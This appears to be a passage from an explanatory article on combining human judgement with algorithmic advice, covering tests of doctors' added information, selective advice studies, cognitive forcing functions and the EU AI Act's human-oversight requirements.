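The less often shuffling reduces the errors, the stronger the evidence that the doctors are using something beyond the score's inputs.

The data covered 3,617 patients at three hospitals. In one run, the researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs and shuffled the decisions within pairs 1,000 times. A swap can change the number of errors only if the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two turned out to need hospital care. This was true of 44 pairs, and the doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of them, compared with about 22 expected from guessing. Alur and colleagues mention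 that the doctors may have asked about things such as blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but aren't among the score's nine inputs.

Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs were informative. Even if the doctors chose correctly in every informative pair, a hospital would need about five such pairs to make luck an unlikely explanation, and at this rate finding five would take more than 200 patients. If the algorithm has too many inputs to match patients on all of them, the hospital can pair patients by the algorithm's prediction instead. The test then shows only whether the doctors add anything to that particular algorithm.

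The result can mislead if the doctor's decision changes the outcome, for example if admitting a patient makes an urgent procedure more likely. This was less of a problem in the bleeding study because a different specialist usually decided on the procedure, and the researchers counted discharged patients who had to come back.

A doctor who passes the test shouldn't necessarily decide alone. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% needed it, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting only patients with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have caught 98% of those who needed care, compared with the doctors' 99%.

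In the 2024 chest X-ray study by Alur and colleagues, all eight algorithms predicted a collapsed lung in the same 148 of 500 patients. The published percentages imply that the algorithms were right about 106 of these patients. The three radiologists were right about 107, 97 and 107. Replacing the algorithms with one of the radiologists for this group would therefore have produced at most one more correct prediction, although all three radiologists did better on a measure that gives no credit for making the same prediction about everyone.

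The three radiologists' opinions were still informative. When the first radiologist saw no collapse, the chance that the patient had one was about 49%, compared with 72% for the group as a whole. A hospital could use that difference to order another scan, though it barely justifies reversing the diagnosis. The study used the majority vote of five other radiologists as the true answer, which may have made the three look more accurate than they were.

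The same reasoning applies when a hospital chooses an algorithm. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) finds that people improve more with a model that has more of the information they lack. A score based on a test the cardiologist never sees might therefore be more useful than a slightly more accurate one based on the cardiologist's own notes.

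### Advising only where it should help

Once the hospital knows that both sources are useful, it can show the doctor advice only when that advice is likely to improve the decision. Noti and Chen trained a second model to do this. A person first estimated a defendant's risk of breaking their release terms. The second model then used the case, the person's estimate and the algorithm's estimate to predict which estimate was closer to the truth. The person saw the algorithm's estimate only if the second model predicted that the algorithm's estimate was closer.

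They tested this with 1,096 online workers, who each assessed 50 defendants. The score below is 1 minus the squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome, so higher is better:

| When people saw the advice | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| At random times | 0.755 |
| Always | 0.770 |
| When the second model expected it to help | 0.781 |
| Only when the algorithm really was closer | 0.825 |

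The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. The last row is an upper limit that no real system could reach, because it uses the true outcomes to decide when to show the advice. The second model correctly showed or withheld the advice in 74% of cases, compared with 42% if it had always shown the advice.

People also followed advice more readily when they saw it less often. When the advice differed from their own estimate, they adopted the exact advice 31% of the time if they always saw it and 74% of the time if the second model selected when to show it. Rarity seems to be part of the reason, because among people who saw advice at random times, those who saw less of it followed it more. But showing advice at random times still led to worse predictions than always showing it, so withholding advice helps only if the system chooses the right advice to withhold.

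Selective advice also changed the kind of mistakes people made. If every estimate above 30% counts as high risk, Noti and Chen's figures imply about 10 fewer false alarms per 100 defendants than with constant advice, but about 3 more misses. Selective advice is worse, then, if a miss is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital that cares mostly about missed heart disease would have to train the second model on how harmful each kind of error is, not just on which source was closer.

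*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) proposes an adviser that considers how likely a particular person is to accept its advice. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) shows that the best policy for a system that can reveal only limited information is to reveal it wherever the expected reduction in human error exceeds a threshold. In its two user studies, teams could do better when a learned policy, rather than people, chose when to reveal information, but the advantage varied between tasks.

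Doctors also sometimes choose to ignore a score. Alur and colleagues imagine one doctor who ignores a score for patients with high blood pressure and another who ignores it for patients aged 65 or over. The best score for the first doctor is the one that is most accurate for patients without high blood pressure, which may not be the best for the second. A hospital comparing scores should therefore test each one on the patients for whom its doctors use it.

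Not everyone may welcome an adviser that sometimes withholds advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 people who made eight financial decisions with advice written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one group, the system told participants that it would advise when its input was likely to help, then withheld advice on two of the middle four decisions, chosen at random. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. Among the 115 people who rated their financial skills highest, 53% of these final recommendations led to a switch in the group that had advice withheld, compared with 38% in the group that always received it. Among everyone else, the figures were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance.

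This suggests that selective advice might help with confident professionals, who tend to ignore good advice. But where one group saw no advice, the other was advised to switch options, even when their first choice was equally good. That may have annoyed the confident participants and made them less receptive later. The final recommendations could also replace one good option with another, so switching wasn't always an improvement. And the participants were people who considered themselves good with money, so the result may not apply to professionals such as cardiologists.

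### Deciding before seeing the advice

A hospital can also require the doctor to record a diagnosis before the assistant's advice appears. This is a cognitive forcing function, an interruption meant to make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three of these: deciding first, waiting 30 seconds for the advice, and having to click to see it. The 199 people in the analysis looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

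These are the results for picking the ingredient, with the three interruptions pooled:

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice after an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The interruptions prevented some bad decisions, but people with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people with an interruption did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67% correct, versus 72%). The interruptions would be more useful where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. On the full task, including the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

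The study found no significant difference between the three interruptions, so it isn't strong evidence that deciding first works better than the other two. People also found the system more complex with an interruption. Those who trusted the AI or liked using it more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a hospital shouldn't choose a design by asking doctors which one they prefer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which extends the idea to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much interruption can make people perform worse.

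Experiments with language models suggest that choosing before seeing advice is fairly weak protection against a persuasive adviser. All of Wolczynski and colleagues' participants chose an option before seeing any advice, and most still switched. Most of Jones and colleagues' students also switched once they had learned from feedback that the assistant was reliable. In the medical trial in *From Tool to Teammate*, doctors benefited from the AI whether its opinion came before or after their own.

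Recording the doctor's first answer also gives the hospital a track record of the doctor's unaided judgement. Every other safeguard here depends on that record, and the hospital can't collect it if the doctor always sees the advice first. The AI still influences the record somewhat, because people learn from past advice. In Noti and Chen's study, participants who always saw the algorithm's estimates almost stopped predicting a risk of zero, although their zero predictions had been more accurate than average. Participants who saw only selected advice kept predicting zero.

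### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

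These duties don't apply yet because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, which include hiring and some work in the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices. An assistant that helps diagnose heart disease would probably fall under the later date.

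The power to overrule an algorithm doesn't help a doctor tell when it is wrong. Suppose an algorithm gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no predictions right, and a doctor overrules 20 of them with no idea which are wrong. On average, the doctor corrects 2 errors and creates 18, so accuracy falls to 74%. A doctor who approves every prediction leaves accuracy at 90%.

Noti and Chen conclude from earlier experiments that people are poor at deciding when to override an algorithm. In one of those experiments, people's first estimates were more accurate than the algorithm's in 36% of cases, and seeing the algorithm's estimate made their predictions worse in about a third of those cases. Training doesn't fully solve this problem, as the trial with doctors in Pakistan showed.

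A hospital can test its check by inserting some wrong predictions into past cases with known outcomes, then counting how many the reviewer catches and how many correct predictions the reviewer rejects. If the algorithm is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who catches half the errors improves accuracy only if they reject fewer than about one in 18 of the correct predictions. Article 14 sets no such standard, so a hospital could formally comply with a reviewer who makes the decisions worse.
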